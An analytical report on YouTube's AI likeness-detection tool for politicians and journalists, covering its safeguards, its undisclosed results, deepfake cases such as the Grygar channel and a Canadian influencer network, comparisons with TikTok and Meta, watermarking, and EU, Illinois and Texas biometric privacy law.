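One of YouTube's three safeguards is identity checks, which it presented in March as a way to "guard against abuse". The checks stop impostors from using likeness detection, but they don't stop a real senator from using it to request the removal of a sketch the senator dislikes.

The second safeguard, case-by-case review, is more relevant. Miller said YouTube evaluates every request to avoid "stifling the very civic discourse we're trying to protect". If reviewers do this carefully, an official should gain little by reporting obvious satire. But outsiders cannot check how careful they are, because YouTube does not publish its decisions on officials' requests. A satirist who receives a privacy notice may also delete a lawful video to avoid trouble, in which case YouTube closes the complaint without judging it.

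An uploader can dispute a likeness claim on grounds of parody, satire or public interest, but Rijo found no timetable for deciding these disputes. If YouTube wrongly blocked a satirical video ten days before an election and took two weeks to restore it, the video would return after the vote.

These safeguards don't cover copyright requests, which enrolled people can also file from the review list. The tool sometimes shows them real footage of themselves. If a critic has used part of a senator's own campaign video, the senator's staff can find it through likeness detection and file a copyright request instead. A determined office could ignore YouTube's advice to consider fair use first. The tool could therefore make it easier to misuse copyright claims against critics, as people have long done, even if reviewers handle every likeness request well.

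So far, the evidence of abuse comes from copyright claims, not likeness requests. The risk of abuse is a good reason for YouTube to publish how many requests officials make and how many it refuses. It is a weaker reason to deny officials the tool, since they could already file privacy complaints.

### Whether the exceptions protect too much

Critics of campaign deepfakes worry instead that the exceptions leave damaging videos online while people are deciding how to vote. Satire does fool some viewers. In late 2025, the campaign of Mike Collins, a Republican congressman from Georgia, posted a deepfake of Jon Ossoff saying he had only seen a farm on Instagram. A friend of an Atlanta Journal-Constitution columnist thought the video was real, according to *Jon Ossoff warned about deepfakes. Now he is one* (2025). Angie Holan, who directs the International Fact-Checking Network, told The Texas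 Tribune that busy people scroll quickly and miss the clues that a video is fake.

Viewers who recognise a video as satire can still form a false belief from it. In another ad by Citizens for Sanity, Talarico wears a dress and sings that one of his favourite things is "changing the gender of all your offspring". Few people would think he really performed the song, but some might conclude that he supports gender surgery for children, which he opposes. Tuquero reports that the group's AI ads appeared on Facebook screens about 1.4 million times.

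Disclosure is only a partial remedy. Daniel Schiff, a researcher on the liar's dividend experiments, told Reuters that research suggests disclaimers do not prevent false ads from persuading voters. But in experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky, warnings did reduce a deepfake's influence, though they did not eliminate it. YouTube is right to consider disclosure, but it should not assume a video is harmless because it carries a faint line of text.

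The case for removing every misleading ad is still weak. Campaigns distorted their opponents' positions long before AI, and Citizens for Sanity could make the same false claim about Talarico in text. Barari and colleagues found that a false text story deceived about as many people as a deepfake did. If YouTube removed the song because it misstates a policy, it would have to judge the accuracy of ordinary political arguments, but only those that included an AI-made face.

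A realistic video in which a candidate says something they never said is different, because viewers may take it as direct evidence. YouTube could keep its exception for satire but require such videos to show a large notice throughout, and remove those that don't. The NRSC could then still have Talarico's posts read aloud, but would have to make it much more obvious that the video was fake. Copies of the video could still lose the notice.

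Stricter treatment would be most useful in small races, where voters know less about the candidates. Miller's promise to protect parody was about world leaders, but Orr was defending a seat in a state legislature, and a fact-checker may never look at a video about her. A fake of Orr with a late disclaimer could therefore do more harm than a fake of Trump with the same disclaimer, but YouTube's guidelines don't distinguish between public figures by prominence.

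## How well has the tool worked?

YouTube has published very little about the results of likeness detection. When the pilot began in March 2026, Axios reported that creators had asked YouTube to take down only a small number of the videos they found over the previous year. Amjad Hanif said this was because most matches were "fairly benign" or even good for the creators' business.

If Hanif is right, creators had little to complain about. But the number of requests could also be low because few people had enrolled, the tool missed many fakes, or creators thought a request was pointless. Even if most fakes of creators are harmless, fakes of politicians may not be.

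### What YouTube has disclosed

YouTube made a similar statement in April, when it opened the tool to entertainers, calling the number of removals so far "very small", according to eWeek's *YouTube Expands AI Likeness Detection to Celebrities* (2026). In December, Diab wrote that "many artists" were already using the tool to find AI-made videos of their faces. None of these statements includes a number. YouTube has not disclosed how many people have enrolled, how many matches they have received, how often it grants their requests or how long it takes to decide. eWeek concluded that until YouTube shared more about accuracy, false matches and removals, the tool looked more useful as an alert system than as a complete answer.

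No candidate or journalist in the pilot group seems to have said publicly, before the midterms on 3 November, what the tool found for them or whether YouTube took anything down. France Télévisions agreed in April to adopt the tool but has not reported any results. No independent test seems to be public either, although a researcher could run a small one by enrolling volunteers, uploading harmless deepfakes of them and counting how many appeared in the volunteers' review lists.

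In September 2025 Hanif told Axios that YouTube was building scalable technology to "actually enforce" the principles of the NO FAKES Act on its platform. A fair test would be whether YouTube now removes more harmful deepfakes, or removes them sooner, than it did when people had to find the videos themselves. YouTube has not published figures for either period.

The number of removals would not be enough to judge the tool, because it depends on five things:

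removals = people enrolled × deepfakes per person × share found × share reported × share granted

The invented figures below produce the same number of removals in three very different situations.

| | Mostly harmless fakes | Weak detection | Few people enrolled |
|---|---|---|---|
| People enrolled | 10,000 | 10,000 | 500 |
| Deepfakes per person | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Share the tool finds | 80% | 8% | 80% |
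| Deepfakes found | 400,000 | 40,000 | 20,000 |
| Share people report | 1% | 10% | 20% |
| Removal requests | 4,000 | 4,000 | 4,000 |
| Share YouTube grants | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| Removals | 3,000 | 3,000 | 3,000 |

YouTube receives about 20 million uploads a day, so it could truthfully call 3,000 removals "very small" in every column, even with weak detection, where the tool would miss 92% of the deepfakes.

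### Why creators report so few matches

Hanif's explanation is plausible for creators. Fans use creators' faces in jokes and tributes, and creators who depend on attention may welcome them. The choice of early users also supports the explanation. MacRumors (2025) reported that YouTube said it first gave the tool to those who "may have the most immediate use" for it. If even these users reported few videos, most of what they saw was probably harmless.

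Some fakes of creators were clearly harmful, though. In January 2026, PPC Land documented scam videos that used creators' likenesses and stayed on YouTube. The report does not show how common these scams were, so it does not contradict Hanif's claim about "most" matches.

The number may also be low because many matches are real clips copied by other channels, not deepfakes. YouTube's privacy policies do not cover genuine footage, PPC Land reported in May, so a creator who found mostly copied clips would file few likeness requests, even if the copying annoyed them.

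Low enrolment could explain the small total, but not why the people who enrolled reported so few of their matches. It may still have limited what Hanif could know. YouTube planned to reach all creators who earn money on the platform by January 2026, so some had used the tool for only about two months when he spoke. For most of the "past year", only a small group of testers used it.

Hanif's remark also covers only the fakes that the tool found. TechRadar's *YouTube declares war on deepfakes with new tool* warns that the tool might not flag highly altered or stylised content. Missing a cartoon version of a creator would do little harm, but missing a convincing fake because the detector classified it as real footage would be much worse. This could well happen, since even commercial detectors often make mistakes. If the tool misses convincing fakes more often than crude ones, its matches will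 make the fakes on YouTube look more benign than they are.

Some creators may also have decided that a request was not worth the effort. Techlicious, a consumer technology site, points out that a person has to file a separate request for each copy of a deepfake, with no clear timeline. A creator who expects the video to reappear on another channel could reasonably archive the match instead. Nobody has published a survey of enrolled creators, so it is unclear how many did this.

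For politicians, the strongest objection is that they attract a different kind of fake than creators do. A fake can bring a creator new subscribers, but a candidate gains nothing from an ad designed to cost them votes. According to PolitiFact, Citizens for Sanity posted six ads with AI-generated content mocking James Talarico over several days. In one, he appears to say that "Jesus Christ was a radical feminist".

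Politicians will therefore probably report a larger share of their matches than creators do. YouTube will probably also refuse a larger share of their requests, because so many campaign fakes are arguably satire. Hanif is probably right about most of the matches that creators had reviewed by March, but his remark is a poor guide to how often politicians need the tool or how often it helps them.

### The astronomer who had to rely on his son

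The tool searches only for people who have enrolled. In one Czech case, the person impersonated had to use YouTube's other procedures. Slížek reports in *Falešný Jiří Grygar kázal na YouTube o Bohu a mimozemšťanech* that a channel called "Dr. Jiří Grygar explains" appeared on YouTube in early September 2026. Grygar, now 90, is a well-known astronomer and populariser of science. In ten videos, a deepfake of him lectured on God, life after death and aliens. The channel gained more than 1,000 subscribers and about 147,000 views in roughly five weeks.

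Somebody sent Grygar's son Lukáš, a journalist, a link through social media. The channel's description claimed that Grygar had personally given permission. Lukáš confirmed that this was false, then commented under several videos that the family objected and wanted the channel closed, but nobody replied.

He then struggled with YouTube's form for reporting the channel. He found an option for imitations of another channel, but none for an AI imitation of a real person. He eventually reported the channel under a general legal issue, supplied links to genuine videos of his father for comparison, and received an automatic confirmation. He also filed a criminal complaint and asked his Facebook followers to report the channel.

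YouTube's impersonation policy covers channels like this one, and the company has a separate complaint form for AI-made content. Lukáš Grygar apparently did not find that form. If he had, YouTube might have rejected his complaint, since it accepts privacy complaints from relatives only in exceptional cases. Better face matching would not have helped in this case, because the obstacle was the reporting procedure.

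Enrolment would probably have helped Grygar, but it might not have caught all ten videos. His son thought the fake looked 15 to 20 years younger than Grygar, and that some videos captured the face better than others. A likeness template made from a selfie taken at 90 could be a poor match for a 70-year-old face. Images from his own uploads would improve the template only if he had posted videos of himself. The imitation was most accurate in its voice and manner of speaking, but the tool does not search for speaking voices.

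Grygar had the advantage of a journalist in the family, which many victims lack. A school board candidate who hasn't enrolled might have nobody with the time or skill to pursue a complaint. YouTube tried to reduce this problem in May by opening the tool to adults in general. Spokesperson Jack Malon promised new and established creators "the same level of protection", according to Engadget's *YouTube's AI deepfake detection tool is now available to all creators*. But people have to know about the tool and sign up before a fake appears, and someone who has never been imitated has little reason to submit an ID and a selfie.

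### The views a fake collects first

A fake Eminem song spread on YouTube in September 2026 without needing to show his face. The track, which lasts almost 12 minutes, shares the title "I'm Back" with a real Eminem song from 2000. It drew more than 100,000 views in about a week, according to *Someone AI-Generated a Completely Fake Eminem Song and It's Going Viral* (Tangermann, 2026), and commenters congratulated Eminem on his return. The video did not carry YouTube's AI label, and its only disclaimer was a line in the description calling it "fan-made".

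YouTube's search engine helped the fake reach viewers. Tangermann found that a search for "Eminem" ranked it above some of the rapper's real hits. Likeness detection does not change a video's ranking while the person it imitates or YouTube's reviewers decide what to do about it.

YouTube introduced its detector for singing voices three months later, and only for artists who take part. It might have found the song if it had existed that September and Eminem had enrolled. YouTube still has no similar detector for a politician's speaking voice cloned over a still photograph.

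The song gained about 14,000 views a day, which gives a rough idea of how many people might watch a deepfake before it is removed. Suppose a deepfake of a candidate spreads at the same rate and the tool flags it immediately. If an aide takes one day to file a request and YouTube takes three days to decide, about 4 × 14,000 = 56,000 people will have watched it before it comes down, assuming one view each. If YouTube decided in one day, that would fall to 28,000.

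Videos do not attract viewers evenly over time. If most people watch a video in its first two days, removing it on the fourth day prevents few views, even though YouTube would record the removal as a success. The time between upload and removal therefore matters at least as much as the number of removals. YouTube has not published either figure.

A candidate who enrols in the middle of a crisis gains even less, because the tool does not cover the videos that prompted them to sign up. According to Techlicious, it also does not start detecting new ones immediately.

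### A network of stolen faces

YouTube's tool searches only YouTube, so a forger can avoid it by posting somewhere else. *Stolen Faces* (Steel, 2026) describes a network of at least 293 accounts, 257 on TikTok and 36 on Instagram, that used deepfakes of real influencers to spread political messages to Canadians. The Media Ecosystem Observatory, the Canadian research group behind the report, believes the network's operators are almost certainly outside North America but does not know what they wanted.

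On 7 August 2026 the network had three active accounts, which posted two videos a day between them. By 4 November, when the researchers stopped collecting data, 157 accounts were posting 108 a day between them. The network had by then posted 3,201 videos with 22.1 million plays, or about 6,900 per video. Its most popular story, an invented 48-hour ultimatum from President Trump, had 5.1 million views. All the accounts were still active on 11 November.

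The forgers took genuine clips, added an AI voice and redrew the speaker's mouth to fit the new words. For example, the American creator Ashley Hetherington posted a video about dating in June. In October an Instagram account used its first 21 seconds to make her appear to talk about Canadian job losses, US tariffs and Alberta's referendum, looping the footage forwards and backwards to fill 200 seconds. The researchers compared the pixels of the two versions on a scale where 1 means identical. Her hair scored 0.90 and her eyes 0.84, but her mouth only 0.61.

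One clip can produce many fakes this way. Another account posted six videos made from a single clip of the creator Andrei Jikh, each with a different script. In one, the fake Jikh claims that Canada's economy is collapsing, and in another that the country is building a future beyond the United States. If the videos had been on YouTube, Jikh would have had to file six requests.

YouTube's face matcher would probably recognise Hetherington or Jikh in such a video, because most of the face is their own. The deepfake detector would be less likely to flag it, since nearly everything in the frame is real footage. TikTok's automatic systems performed poorly, and the platform labelled only 4% of the videos built on real creators' footage as AI-generated. The network did not disclose its use of AI in any of them.

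The network also shows a weakness in trying to protect elections by protecting politicians' faces. It used the faces of people who were not running for office to spread false political stories during the US midterms, two Canadian provincial elections and the Alberta referendum. If enrolment made prominent politicians harder to imitate, forgers could switch to less prominent people whom viewers still trust.

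### How TikTok and Meta approach the problem

TikTok began testing its own likeness detection with creators in July 2026, according to Priyadarshini's *After YouTube, TikTok is testing its own AI likeness detection tool* (2026). It announced a global launch for public figures on 20 November, according to CP24's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026). This was 17 days after the US midterms, too late for candidates in those elections. TikTok was preparing for Europe, where nine EU countries had elections in the following 12 months, according to the Ukrainian legal newspaper Закон і Бізнес's *Полювання на дипфейки* (2026).

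TikTok's procedure resembles YouTube's. A politician or official verifies their identity, TikTok searches for AI-made content that uses their likeness, and they can report what it finds to TikTok's safety staff. *TikTok introduces new AI detection tool to combat deepfakes* (Kitson, 2026) describes two notable differences. On TikTok, a certified outside company checks the person's identity, whereas on YouTube they send their ID to YouTube. TikTok also alerts people to suspicious accounts, not just videos, which could have helped Grygar, whose imitator built a channel around him.

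TikTok's tool is less open than YouTube's. CNA's *TikTok launches tool to help public figures detect deepfakes globally* (2026) reports that the tool is for politicians and accounts with many followers. A television presenter might qualify through their following, but a local newspaper reporter probably would not. TikTok is also introducing the tool in phases, so eligible people may have to wait.

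Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, started earlier and took a narrower approach. In October 2024 it announced that it was testing face matching to combat "celeb-bait", scam ads that use a famous person's image. When Meta's systems flag an ad as a possible scam, they compare the face in it with the public figure's profile pictures on Facebook and Instagram. If the faces match and Meta concludes that the ad is a scam, it blocks the ad. Meta selected the public figures and let them opt out, but in the EU and the UK it later asked them to opt in.

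| | YouTube | TikTok | Meta's 2024 scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who may join | Adults who verify their identity, except in some countries | Politicians, officials and accounts with many followers | Public figures whom Meta selects |
| What the company searches | Each new upload, once | Videos and accounts on TikTok | Ads that Meta already suspects are scams |
| Who has to act | The enrolled person requests removal | The enrolled person reports the video or account | Nobody outside Meta |
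| Who decides | YouTube | TikTok | Meta |
| Results published | "Very small" number of removals | None found | No figures when the test was announced |

Meta's approach is clearly faster because it does not wait for the public figure to review a list. Meta can skip that review because almost nobody defends a fraudulent ad as satire, so a mistake rarely suppresses political speech. But the focus on scams makes the approach less useful to a candidate. Meta's matcher would not check an attack ad with a fake Talarico, because such an ad is not a financial scam.

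A candidate who wants protection on all these platforms has to enrol separately on each. Removing a video from YouTube does not remove copies on TikTok, and the companies have not announced a shared system for alerting each other to confirmed deepfakes. Such a system would be technically simple for exact copies, since a platform could share a digital fingerprint of the video without sharing anyone's face data. Agreeing on the rules would be harder, because each company sets its own limits on satire.

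### Marking videos when they are made

Likeness detection searches for fakes of a particular person. The alternative is to mark AI-made videos when they are created, so that platforms can recognise them whoever they depict. Two common methods are signed metadata and invisible watermarks.

The main standard for metadata comes from the Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA), and its records are called Content Credentials. When a program creates or edits a video, it writes a record of what it did, such as "made with AI". It also calculates a hash, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file, and signs the record with a secret key. By checking the signature and recalculating the hash, a platform can confirm which program signed the record and that nobody has changed the file since. TikTok adopted the standard in 2024, joining companies including Adobe and OpenAI, according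 to *TikTok Launches AI Detection Tools for 2027 Elections* (Chen, 2026).

Metadata is stored alongside the picture, so it is easy to lose. Recording the screen creates a new file without it, and many websites strip it from uploads. A watermark such as Google's SynthID is harder to remove because the generator hides it in the picture, as small pixel changes that viewers cannot see but a matching program can detect. It can survive ordinary compression and cropping, though a determined forger may damage it.

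Watermarks and metadata can identify AI-made files only if the generator adds them. Kitson describes a free checker, launched alongside TikTok's likeness tool, that lets anyone upload a file to find out whether AI made it. It reads the watermarks and metadata added by apps from TikTok's parent company ByteDance, such as CapCut, and cannot identify anything else. Google has offered a similar check in its Gemini app since December 2025, for videos made or edited with Google's AI. A reporter who gets a negative result from both checks has ruled out only ByteDance's and Google's tools.

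Where a mark is present, it solves several problems that likeness detection cannot. It works without anyone enrolling or submitting a selfie, and a platform can read it during upload, before the video has any views. A mark can also cover sound, so a marked version of the Eminem song could have carried a label from its first day.

A watermark does not identify the person in a video or show whether they agreed to it. If Talarico's campaign and his opponents used the same generator, their videos would carry the same watermark. Detecting a watermark also usually leads to a label, and experiments have found that a warning reduces a deepfake's influence without eliminating it. Likeness detection gives the person a chance to have the video removed.

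The two approaches would work best together. If YouTube's face matcher finds a politician in a video that carries a valid AI watermark, YouTube doesn't have to guess whether the footage is synthetic. The politician would then have fewer videos to review, and YouTube could reserve its deepfake detector for unmarked videos. YouTube already reads such watermarks for its automatic labels, so it has the necessary technology.

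### Google's interest on both sides

Google, which owns YouTube, makes tools that can produce the fakes, as Gizmodo pointed out about Veo 3 when the pilot began. Google also offers a music generator, Lyria, while YouTube introduces protection for singers against AI imitations.

Google sells access to AI video and song generators, and YouTube earns advertising revenue from what people make with them. In December, YouTube stopped paying for fully AI-generated music out of subscriptions but still allowed such tracks to earn advertising money. Waleed Diab told Flynn that YouTube's philosophy is "not to de-platform or remove content entirely, but to provide guardrails". He added that musicians should not lose revenue or their place in recommendations for using Lyria.

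That policy is reasonable for a songwriter who uses AI to finish a melody. It also gives YouTube a commercial reason to prefer a system in which fakes stay up until somebody complains. The person imitated then has to find the harm in each video, and YouTube keeps any video they miss or tolerate.

The conflict of interest is real but easy to exaggerate. Forgers can use many other generators, so deepfakes of politicians would still reach YouTube if Google withdrew Veo. Veo marks its videos with SynthID, which makes them easier for YouTube to identify than unmarked videos from other generators. Google can also refuse to generate videos of real politicians, which protects them better than any search for deepfakes afterwards.

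YouTube acknowledged in September 2025 that it had modified videos with AI without their creators' consent, according to PPC Land. If this processing leaves traces of AI in genuine footage, a detector that looks for such traces could become less reliable.

Google could settle part of this argument by publishing the share of deepfakes reported by enrolled people that carry a SynthID watermark, which it probably already has the data to calculate. A low share would suggest that most of these deepfakes were made with other companies' generators, though some forgers may have removed the watermark. If the share is high, politicians are using one Google product to find the output of another, and Google could protect them sooner by tightening the limits on what Veo can generate.

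## What happens to the face data?

To use likeness detection, a politician or journalist has to give personal data to Google, which also makes the video generator Veo. YouTube stores their legal name, a video of their face and their likeness template. To find matches, YouTube also scans the faces of everyone else in new uploads, which is harder to justify legally because those people have not agreed to it.

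### What YouTube keeps

YouTube assigns a unique identifier to the selfie video, name and template, and keeps them in an internal database. Details from the government ID also go into the person's payments profile, the part of a Google account that holds billing information. This table is based on YouTube's help page.

| Data | Where YouTube keeps it | Who may see it | How to delete it |
|---|---|---|---|
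| Selfie video | Internal database | Staff reviewing a removal request may see a screenshot | Turn off the tool or delete the account |
| Full legal name | Internal database | Colleagues who review matches, if several people have enrolled through one channel | Turn off the tool or delete the account |
| Likeness template | Internal database | Not specified | Turn off the tool or delete the account |
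| Details from the government ID | Payments profile | The account holder; others not specified | Delete them from the payments profile |
| Images from the person's own videos | In the videos; YouTube mentions no separate copy | Anyone who can watch the videos | Delete the videos |

YouTube promises to delete the selfie video, name and template when someone turns off the tool, but it describes the payments profile separately, as something the person can delete. A senator who turned off the tool after an election might therefore leave ID details in that profile without realising it. YouTube does not specify which ID details it keeps. This matters to an official who has received threats, because many driving licences show a home address.

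A reporter who works under a pen name could reveal her legal name to everyone with access to the review list if she and her colleagues enrol through their newspaper's channel. YouTube shows each person's legal name beside their matches so that the team can tell whose face is in which video.

After someone turns off the tool, YouTube may take up to 24 hours to stop finding matches. It sets no deadline for deleting the data.

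### The three-year limit

YouTube keeps the selfie video, name and template for up to three years after the person last signed in to YouTube. Each sign-in restarts the three years, even if the person never opens the review list.

If a candidate enrols in September 2026 and last signs in on 3 November 2026, YouTube could keep her data until 3 November 2029. If she signs in once more on 1 June 2028, even just to watch a video, the limit moves to 1 June 2031. The limit therefore only protects people who abandon their accounts. Someone who regularly watches YouTube while signed in never reaches it, even if they have forgotten that they enrolled.

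Since April 2026, YouTube has allowed entertainers to enrol without a channel. Some of them may never sign in, and YouTube has also not explained when the three-year limit would start for them.

YouTube applies a stricter retention limit to its AI avatars, digital doubles that people make of themselves for AI-generated videos. According to its privacy notice for AI features, YouTube deletes an avatar's face and voice recordings if the person does not use or access them for three years. Watching other videos does not appear to extend that period. YouTube could adopt the same rule for likeness detection by counting from the last time someone opened the review list. A politician who has both an avatar and a likeness template must delete them separately.

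### Whether the data trains AI

Anyone who enrols must consent to YouTube using their face data to run the tool. An optional checkbox also lets YouTube use their face and voice templates to improve its detection models. They can untick the box at any time, but YouTube does not explain what happens to models it has already improved with their data.

YouTube says the data people provide at sign-up "isn't used to train Google's generative AI models without your consent". These models create new videos and images.

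In December 2025, experts told the American broadcaster CNBC that Google's privacy policy could allow it to train AI models on the face data. Biometric Update's *Google allows biometrics for YouTube likeness detection to be used in AI training* quotes the policy, under which Google may use "public content, including biometric information" to help train its AI models. YouTube replied that it never used likeness detection data in this way. It had no plans to change the privacy policy but was "considering ways to make the in-product language clearer".

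Vermillio, a company that finds unauthorised uses of its clients' likenesses, made the accusation more forcefully in *YouTube Exploiting Your Likeness is not a “False Alarm”*, arguing that the policy "leaves the door wide open" to training on biometric data. Vermillio sells a competing service, so it had a commercial reason to discourage people from using YouTube's, though that doesn't make its reading of the policy wrong.

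The quoted passage is about public content. Read literally, it does not cover a selfie video sent to YouTube for an identity check, because that video is not public. It could cover the speeches and interviews a politician has posted on YouTube, whether or not the politician has enrolled. Refusing to enrol would therefore do little for someone whose main worry is that Google might train its models on their public appearances.

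YouTube's assurances became more specific after the dispute. When the pilot for politicians and journalists began in March 2026, YouTube pledged not to train Google's generative models on the sign-up data. Biometric Update's *Use of deepfakes to manipulate social media users grows* described this pledge as a clarification prompted by the media reports. PPC Land reported that by May the help page contained the sentence about generative models quoted above. Rijo confirmed in November that enrolment alone does not authorise model training.

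The words "without your consent" still leave some uncertainty, because YouTube does not explain what would count as consent to train Veo. The optional checkbox should not count, since YouTube describes it as covering only detection models. YouTube could remove the doubt by promising never to use the data for generative models, or to ask for separate consent first.

None of these reports presents evidence that Google has trained a generative model on an enrolled person's selfie or template. The experts criticized what the policy would allow in future. Nobody outside Google can check whether it keeps its promise, and the company can revise a help page much more easily than a contract.

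### Scanning everyone else

YouTube scans the face of everyone in a video, "including adults and children", because it cannot otherwise tell whether an enrolled senator appears. If each of the 20 million videos uploaded in a day showed one face, YouTube would scan 7.3 billion faces a year, counting repeat appearances. Nearly all of them would belong to people who had never signed up. Children cannot benefit directly, because only adults can enrol.

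YouTube says that it immediately discards the data on faces that match nobody, and that the tool "isn't designed to, and can't" identify people who have not enrolled. It also denies that the tool performs facial recognition on everyone in its videos.

As YouTube describes the tool, it cannot identify people who have not enrolled. If a face matches none of the templates, the system can determine only that it does not belong to an enrolled person. But it needs some description of the face to make the comparison. If that description is a list of numbers, as in most modern systems, a bystander's list would probably identify them as well as a senator's list identifies the senator. YouTube cannot name the bystander because it has no template to compare the list with, but it could make one from a labelled photograph.

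The protection for bystanders therefore depends on YouTube deleting the data at once and creating templates only for people who consent. Both practices are valuable because YouTube cannot leak or misuse data it does not have. But they are promises about how YouTube runs the system, and a future owner or a government with enough legal power might want to change them.

### What EU law requires

Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, a company needs a legal basis to use personal data. YouTube relies on consent for enrolled people and on "legitimate interests" for the rest of the scanning. Legitimate interests allow a company to use data without permission if it has a genuine reason, the use is necessary, and the interests of the people affected do not outweigh that reason. Under the regulation, children's interests need particular care.

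The GDPR gives biometric data extra protection. Article 9 prohibits companies from processing it "for the purpose of uniquely identifying a natural person" unless an exception applies. Explicit consent is one of the exceptions, but legitimate interests is not. If Article 9 covers the scan of a bystander's face, YouTube's stated basis is not enough.

YouTube could argue that Article 9 does not apply to the bystander because the company is trying to identify only the senator and discards every other face without learning whose it is.

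The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's national privacy regulators, rejects this argument in a very similar example. The EDPB's (2026) summary of its guidelines on video devices describes a hotel that uses facial recognition to alert the manager when a VIP arrives. The VIPs have agreed to be in the database, but the hotel still needs consent from every guest it scans. Without it, the hotel must not capture the other guests' biometric data. datenrecht.ch, a Swiss legal site, explains that the rule applies even though the hotel has no templates of those guests and so cannot identify them.

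YouTube is in much the same position as the hotel, with enrolled people in place of VIPs. It cannot obtain consent from everyone in 20 million videos a day, many of whom do not know they were filmed. YouTube's reliance on legitimate interests therefore looks weak on the EDPB's view.

However, the guidelines are about cameras in physical places, and they are the regulators' interpretation, which a court could reject. The law firm Hunton's summary, *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Data Processing Through Video Devices*, says that businesses using biometric recognition for their own purposes will need everyone's explicit consent "in most cases", which leaves room for exceptions. DIGITALEUROPE (2019), a trade association for technology companies, had urged the board to limit the stricter rules to data that clearly meets the GDPR's definition. YouTube could also argue that its search protects people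 from impersonation, whereas the hotel only wants to greet important guests. But a good purpose does not in itself create an exception to Article 9.

YouTube might reduce the problem by checking for signs of AI first and comparing faces only in the videos its deepfake detector flagged. If the detector wrongly flagged 5% of real videos, as in the earlier example, YouTube would skip the comparison for the other 95%. However, a fake the detector missed would never reach the face matcher. YouTube has not disclosed which check comes first. No regulator or court seems to have ruled on the tool.

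### What Illinois and Texas add

The strictest US rules come from Illinois's 2008 Biometric Information Privacy Act. Before a company scans someone's face geometry, it must tell them in writing what it is collecting, why and for how long, and get a written release. According to Techlicious, people can sue for $1,000 per violation, or $5,000 if the company acted intentionally or recklessly. At the lower rate, a company that violated the law once for each of a million Illinois residents would owe $1 billion.

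YouTube asks enrolled people for consent during sign-up. Its retention limit resembles the Illinois rule, which requires a company to destroy the data within three years of the person's last interaction with the company. But the Illinois deadline comes earlier if the company has achieved its original purpose for collecting the data. A former candidate could argue that YouTube's purpose ended with her political career. YouTube could reply that forgers might still imitate her and that she can turn off the tool at any time.

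For everyone else, the closest precedent is *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms, Inc.* (2024), decided by the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers California. Clayton Zellmer had never used Facebook, but his friends had uploaded photographs of him. Facebook's photo-tagging feature converted each face into a string of numbers called a face signature. It compared the signature with the templates of the uploader's friends who had turned on face recognition, then deleted the signature.

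The judges held that the Illinois law protects people who have no relationship with a company, even if obtaining their consent is impractical. Zellmer still lost because the court decided that the law covers only data capable of identifying someone, and found no evidence that Facebook's signatures could do so. A Facebook product manager had testified that nobody could reverse-engineer the signatures, and that they existed for a fraction of a second. Zellmer offered evidence that a signature could predict age and gender, but this did not show that it could identify him.

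The decision helps YouTube, whose tool also discards faces that match nobody. But the court ruled "on the record before us", so in another case an expert might persuade a court that a list of numbers can identify a stranger if someone compares it with a named photograph, without reconstructing the face. The judges also left open whether creating a signature and deleting it almost immediately counts as collecting it. The ruling does not bind Illinois courts, as Williams points out in *Ninth Circuit Ruling Could Lower BIPA Risk but Threat Remains*.

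Techlicious reports that a case against Apple over the face data it uses to organise photo albums is going ahead as a class action. Apple says the data cannot reconstruct a face and is not linked to a name, but this did not get the case dismissed.

YouTube has already faced a lawsuit over scanning faces in uploads. Users in Illinois alleged that it stored face scans without consent through Face Blur, which hides faces in videos, and a tool that picks video thumbnails. YouTube argued that "it would be impossible to locate and secure consent from everyone" who appears in its videos. In June 2023, Judge James Donato refused to dismiss the case (*Colombo v. YouTube, LLC*, FindLaw). He put off the question of people who do not use YouTube.

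The court never decided that question, because YouTube and Google settled for $6,022,500, as Mealey's reported in *$6 Million Settlement Approved In YouTube Biometric Privacy Class Action* (2026). Donato gave final approval on 8 January 2026, two months before YouTube opened the pilot, according to Top Class Actions (2026). It expected each claimant to receive about $900. The companies denied the allegations. The settlement is weak evidence about likeness detection, because the users accused YouTube of keeping the scans, while YouTube says the new tool discards them.

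Texas law also requires a company to inform people and get their consent before it captures their face geometry for a commercial purpose. Only the state's attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $25,000 per violation, so a bystander in Texas cannot sue YouTube under it, but the state can seek very large sums. Michigan Public (2025) reported that Google and Meta have each paid Texas about $1.4 billion over allegations that included the misuse of facial recognition data. Google's payment also settled claims about location tracking and private browsing.

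### Where the tool is unavailable

YouTube does not list the countries where likeness detection is unavailable or say why it is unavailable there. Biometric privacy law plausibly explains some of the gaps. Others might exist because YouTube cannot verify local ID documents or has not finished introducing the tool.

EU law does not seem to have kept the tool out of Europe completely. France Télévisions agreed to adopt it in April 2026, and the two legal bases YouTube cites come from European privacy law. This suggests that YouTube considers the tool lawful in at least part of the EU, but it may not be available in every member state. Politicians in other member states may have to check YouTube Studio to see whether they have the option.

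YouTube does not mention excluding any US states, so candidates in Illinois and Texas can presumably enrol. Vimeo, a smaller video platform, withholds some AI features from users in Illinois because it cannot identify everyone in a video and so cannot ask for their permission. YouTube has the same problem but apparently accepts more legal risk, perhaps because it relies on the Zellmer decision.

### Whether enrolment is worth the cost

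For a well-known politician, the extra loss of privacy is fairly small. Anyone with suitable software can already make a template of a senator's face from public speeches. Google gains a verified link between the face, the legal name and an ID. A thief who stole the selfie video might use it to try to pass other companies' identity checks, and the senator could not change their face as they would a password. But the search is likely to be useful to leading politicians, because forgers often target them.

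The same reasoning applies to a television presenter, but not to an investigative reporter who keeps their face off the internet. Enrolment would give Google a face it might not otherwise be able to connect with a name. The reporter would gain little, since people are unlikely to make deepfakes using a face that viewers do not recognise.

Reporters who investigate Google have another reason to hesitate, because they would be giving biometric data to the company they are investigating. Governments may also seek the data. The Illinois law allows a company to depart from its deletion schedule if it receives a valid warrant or subpoena. A reporter's own government already has the photograph from any ID it issued, so foreign governments may be the greater concern.

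YouTube scans a person's face whenever they appear in a new video, even if they refuse to enrol. People who refuse can still report fakes through the ordinary privacy process, but they lose the automatic search and the simpler procedure that lets a press office act for them. The loss is serious for a candidate whose staff cannot search YouTube every day and minor for someone forgers have never imitated.

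Malwarebytes' *YouTube wants your face to fight deepfakes* (2026) reports a broader objection from privacy advocates, who say the tool could normalize giving biometric data to large technology companies. This concern grew when YouTube opened the tool to adults in general, many of whom are much less likely than a senator to need it.

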